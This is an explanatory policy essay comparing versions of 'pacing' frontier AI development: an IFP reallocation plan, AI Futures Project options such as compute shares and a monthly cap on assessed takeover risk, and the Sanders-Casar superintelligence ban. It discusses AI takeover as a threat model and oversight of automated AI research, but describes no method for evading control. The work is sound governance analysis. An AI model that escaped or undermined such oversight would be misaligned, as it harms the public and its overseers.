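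The numbers are guesses, and they are most useful for finding where two people disagree. Leaving out a possible version distorts the result more than getting a weight slightly wrong. Someone who listed the possible forms of a "federal AI safety law" in early 2026 could easily have left out the one that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, which combined safety rules with a three-year block on state laws. An average can also hide the risk of a disaster, so it is reasonable to refuse a proposal with a one-in-five chance of irreversible harm, however good the other versions are.

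### The Institute for Progress version

IFP calls "pacing" vague and offers its own definition. Experts would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or researching how to make AI safer and society more resilient.

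Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. Anthropic's Mythos brought a sudden jump in hacking ability, and IFP mainly wants to keep jumps of that size from happening every day. This version of pacing would disappoint anyone who wants AI progress to slow down now.

IFP also leaves open whether pacing should apply to research above a certain speed or on particular capabilities, and whether the government should influence where the freed resources go. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines on these points and on how much human oversight automated research needs. But IFP doesn't recommend that anyone commit to following the guidelines, and crossing a threshold would only make officials consider a reallocation.

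The vaguest part of the proposal is the word "incentivizing". A government can encourage a company to move its chips with a tax credit or a ruinous fine, and a company that would welcome the credit might sue over the fine. IFP has narrowed the phrase considerably, mostly by ruling out an immediate slowdown, but it could still mean several different policies.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

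The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, is much more worried about human extinction. Its *How to pace the US frontier* appeared about a week after the letter and defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. The team put its proposals together in less than a week and calls them tentative, but they are far more specific than IFP's.

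The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. Companies might get around this by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find ways to run the models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

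Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, so a company that now uses half its computing power for this would have to cut that share to a tenth of its current size.

Companies would have to publish the research they do with their safety share because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and most projects involve both. A company that used its safety share to build a better model would fund the work alone and then hand the results to its rivals. But companies may keep their newest code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work. Companies would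 also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since a friendly customer could otherwise do their research for them.

Instead of setting shares, the government could let companies use AI for research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, the newest model they could use would have about a quarter of the horizon of the latest one. The rule would restrict companies most if AI began to improve very quickly. People who doubt that this will happen may accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect. The public would also often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it. The paper seems less sure of this option than of the others. It lists the option among its four recommendations, but near the end describes it as one that was left out and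 hasn't been examined in much depth.

The last option is to cap risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to a disaster such as an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to stay below a limit, perhaps 1% a month. The AI Futures Project thinks this could be the best system because it rewards a company for making AI safer, while the other options reward it only for going slower. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could punish a firm it disliked by disputing an estimate that nobody can check. A fixed share of computing power is harder to abuse this way because it is the same for everyone.

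A monthly cap can also allow a very large total risk. In the AI Futures Project's illustration, three companies are racing, and at full speed it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the top experts at nearly everything. If each company runs a 1% risk every month and the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 42% over 18 months and about 60% over 30 months. So a cap that slowed development without making each month safer would allow more risk in total. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1% is enormous compared with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that aviation rules allow, but it estimates that racing at full speed would carry a 75% risk.

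They also provide a checklist for describing any pacing proposal, which covers its target, mechanism, the authority behind it, the auditor and what the auditor may see. The last item is a good addition to the eight questions above, because an auditor who sees only published documents can't check much. The checklist leaves out when the proposal ends and who pays for it.

Even with a clear definition, this small team disagrees about timing. All of them are confident that strict pacing would be right once companies would rather fire their human programmers than give up AI, but their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some think strict pacing would already be a good idea and others think it would make little difference, but they all support trying a moderate form now.

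### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. For its first three weeks, it too was partly vague because they had not yet released the full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also included AI that could disempower humanity.

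The definition was narrower when the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. It covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to their announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The earlier wording might have banned products that were on sale, because the best chatbots arguably already match an ordinary person across a broad range of tasks. The new wording probably wouldn't, but the announcement leaves open whether the AI has to outperform an average person or an expert.

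President Trump made the term "superintelligence" more confusing that same week. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the UN he would encourage superintelligence, and that he had ordered US government documents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Federal reports may therefore use the term for ordinary software such as a spam filter, while the bill uses it for a hypothetical machine.

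The bill also contains a pause on "advanced" AI, which would matter much sooner than the ban. It covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations. It estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Leading companies rarely publish the figure for their newest models, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are almost certainly above 10^25 too.

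Some strong models would fall below the threshold. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is to multiply a model's active parameters by the number of word fragments in its training text, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, this gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on that model, and R1's release the following month caused a sharp fall in American technology shares. An American company could legally train a model of that size throughout the pause if it obeyed the bill's other prohibitions.

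Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit existing chatbots, though later models would need approval. But according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a chatbot that had started giving dangerous advice. The sponsors want the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but the pause would begin before the department was ready.

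The pause in the Sanders proposal would start at once and end when a new AI department was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau didn't open until a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. A new AI department could easily take as long. A president could also make the pause permanent by leaving a few posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. Two people who support the pause "as written" may therefore expect it to last for very different lengths of time.

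The penalties are clearer. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

The table compares how three of these versions answer the eight questions.

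| Question | IFP | AI Futures Project's minimum shares | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it bind? | Frontier companies, presumably | US frontier companies | Any person or entity |
| Which activity? | Automated AI research with severe risks | All use of computing power | Training, changing or newly releasing advanced AI; any work on superintelligence |
| Threshold | Left to future guidelines | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety work | 10^25 operations for the pause |
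| Who decides? | Open | US government | Secretary of a new department |
| How does anyone check? | Open; IFP wants research on verification | Auditors inside the companies | Monitoring and inspection by the department |
| Penalty | Open | Open | Prison, industry bans, dissolution |
| When does it end? | Open | Open; the government adjusts the shares | Pause ends when the department is staffed and has rules; the ban is permanent |
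| Who pays? | Open | Companies give up research; who pays the auditors is open | Companies lose development time; the department needs a budget |

### The same six versions through two pairs of eyes

The invented scores below compare each version with having no new policy, on a scale from −5 to +5. One reader favours a pause because she thinks automated research could soon get out of control. The other opposes one because he expects slower progress and worries about lost medical research and competition from China.

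| Version | Reader who favours a pause | Reader who opposes one |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's thresholds and reallocation | +1. Useful preparation, but progress could still speed up | +1. Cheap, and spreads existing AI faster |
| Temporary pause | +4. Stops the most dangerous work quickly | −4. Stops useful work with no agreed end |
| Minimum shares of computing power | +3. Slows progress and pays for safety research | −3. Removes most capability research |
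| Nine-month rule | +2. Gives people time to check a model before it builds the next one | −1. Costs little if he is right about progress |
| Cap on assessed risk | +2. Good if the assessors are, but 1% a month is a lot | −2. Gives officials too much discretion |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | +3. Strong and binding, but could block safety repairs | −5. Freezes an industry and threatens prison |

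The reader who opposes a pause should support "pacing" only if he is at least 75% sure that it will turn into something like IFP's plan. This assumes that the other five versions, which average −3, are all equally likely. That much confidence may be reasonable while Trump is president. The Standard notes that one of his executive orders already rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release.

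The reader who favours a pause gives every version a positive score, but endorsing the phrase could still leave her worse off, because a weak law can use up the support that a stronger one needed. If passing IFP's version ended a 30% chance of a temporary pause, she would gain 1 and lose 1.2. She should therefore ask whether the weak version would lead to a stronger one later or replace it. IFP's guidelines seem more likely to lead to a stronger law, since officials can't enforce thresholds that nobody has written.

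The nine-month rule could be a good basis for a bargain, because both readers can accept it without agreeing about the future. She values it because she expects AI to accelerate. He doesn't expect that, so he doesn't mind the rule much and might agree to it in exchange for faster approval of new data centres.

The ban is a possible version of "pacing", but an unlikely one at the moment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several AI company employees endorsed the ban, and that Casar told reporters it targets AI systems that build better versions of themselves. The letter is about the same kind of system, but many of its signers wanted only the option to slow down. The bill was still in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends. Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors in the House, wants Democrats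 to take up a pause and a ban on their first day in control. Even then, they would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. The ban probably deserves a weight of a few per cent in an assessment of the letter, and its definitions would be worth checking again if somebody reintroduces it.

### What expert surveys can add

In a late 2022 survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with knowledge of AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 responded. Their answers are now mostly of historical interest because they predate nearly all the systems and laws discussed here. The respondents also came largely from a community that already worried about catastrophic risks from AI, so they couldn't represent the whole field.

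A survey like this covers many goals quickly, but it has to describe each one briefly, which makes the scores hard to interpret. A low score might mean that an expert understood the goal and thought it would do harm, or that the expert could picture both a good and a bad version and settled on the middle. High scores can be ambiguous too, since two people may both approve of "better oversight" when one is thinking of audits and the other of a licensing agency. Surveys should include "too unclear to rate" as an answer and report it separately from "don't know". If half the panel chose it, the sponsors would learn that they need a draft of the proposal more than another study.

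Ojanen and colleagues' 2025 European survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. This can help with vague wording, because the organisers can rewrite a question after reading the first round's comments, but it doesn't remove the problem. The panel rated enforcement resources as important for keeping the AI Act up to date without having to say how many inspectors were needed or who would pay for them. That item scored higher than a technology-neutral definition of AI, perhaps partly because the experts could support it without settling those difficult details, while a definition made them think about its wording.

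A more useful survey would show experts several written versions of a proposal, such as the six above, and ask separately how good each version would be and how likely the proposal is to become it. If the experts disagreed mostly about how good the versions were, better evidence on the versions' effects might narrow the disagreement. If they disagreed mostly about the likelihoods, like Maya and Tom, the sponsors could do more to narrow it by publishing a text. AI experts aren't necessarily good at judging the likelihoods, which depend largely on Congress, so the panel should include people who have worked there.

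### Drafting early without fixing too much

Writing the law is the surest way to reduce doubt about what a proposal means. Campaigners can publish model legislation, a complete bill that any legislature can adopt or change, before a legislator sponsors it. A draft makes gaps easy to see because a bill without a penalty or an end date looks unfinished, while an open letter without them doesn't. It also shows which supporters will leave once they see the details. Losing them hurts the campaign, but it is better to find out before the vote.

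Members of Congress sometimes define their terms themselves, as Obernolte and Trahan did in their June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists "catastrophic risk", "material modification" and even acceptable levels of risk mitigation among the defined terms. Critics can challenge definitions like these much more easily than they can challenge a vague word like "pace".

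A number chosen in haste risks becoming permanent. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a threshold meant to apply only until the Commerce Department devised something better. The number remained in use after the order ended, because Californian legislators had already put it into a bill and later drafters followed them. A 2025 Senate bill, as summarised by Congress Docket, uses the same number and almost the same phrase. Sanders and Casar changed the number to 10^25 but kept the wording. Drafters copy existing text, partly because a number that others have used is easier to defend than a new one.

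A model bill should set firm rules for the things that go out of date slowly, such as who decides, how a company can appeal and who may inspect it. It should also provide a quick way to change thresholds and percentages. The 2025 Senate bill makes such changes hard, because a new definition would require both a rule from the Secretary of Energy and the approval of Congress, which brings back all the usual veto points. Under the Sanders bill, the secretary would adjust the threshold every year. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act goes further by requiring the first update within 90 days of enactment, which is less time than METR's time horizon takes to double.

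Drafters can also show how unsure they are by printing two or three possible thresholds side by side, with the reasons for each and a list of the existing models it would cover. For the 10^25 threshold, such a list would have shown readers that GPT-4 was above it and DeepSeek-V3 below. The AI Futures Project recommends trying its proposals out before they become urgent, starting with a safety share of 5% to 20%. A trial at three or four companies would show whether publishing safety research gives away too many secrets, and Congress could then write the percentage into law with some idea of its effects.

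Drafting in detail makes more sense for some versions of "pacing" than for others. Anyone who wants a reporting duty or a right for auditors to enter a company can write the whole bill now, because its main parts don't depend on how capable next year's models are. It is too early to draft a cap on risk in that detail, because nobody has shown that assessors can tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one. A bill that named a figure today would make that figure seem better supported than it is.
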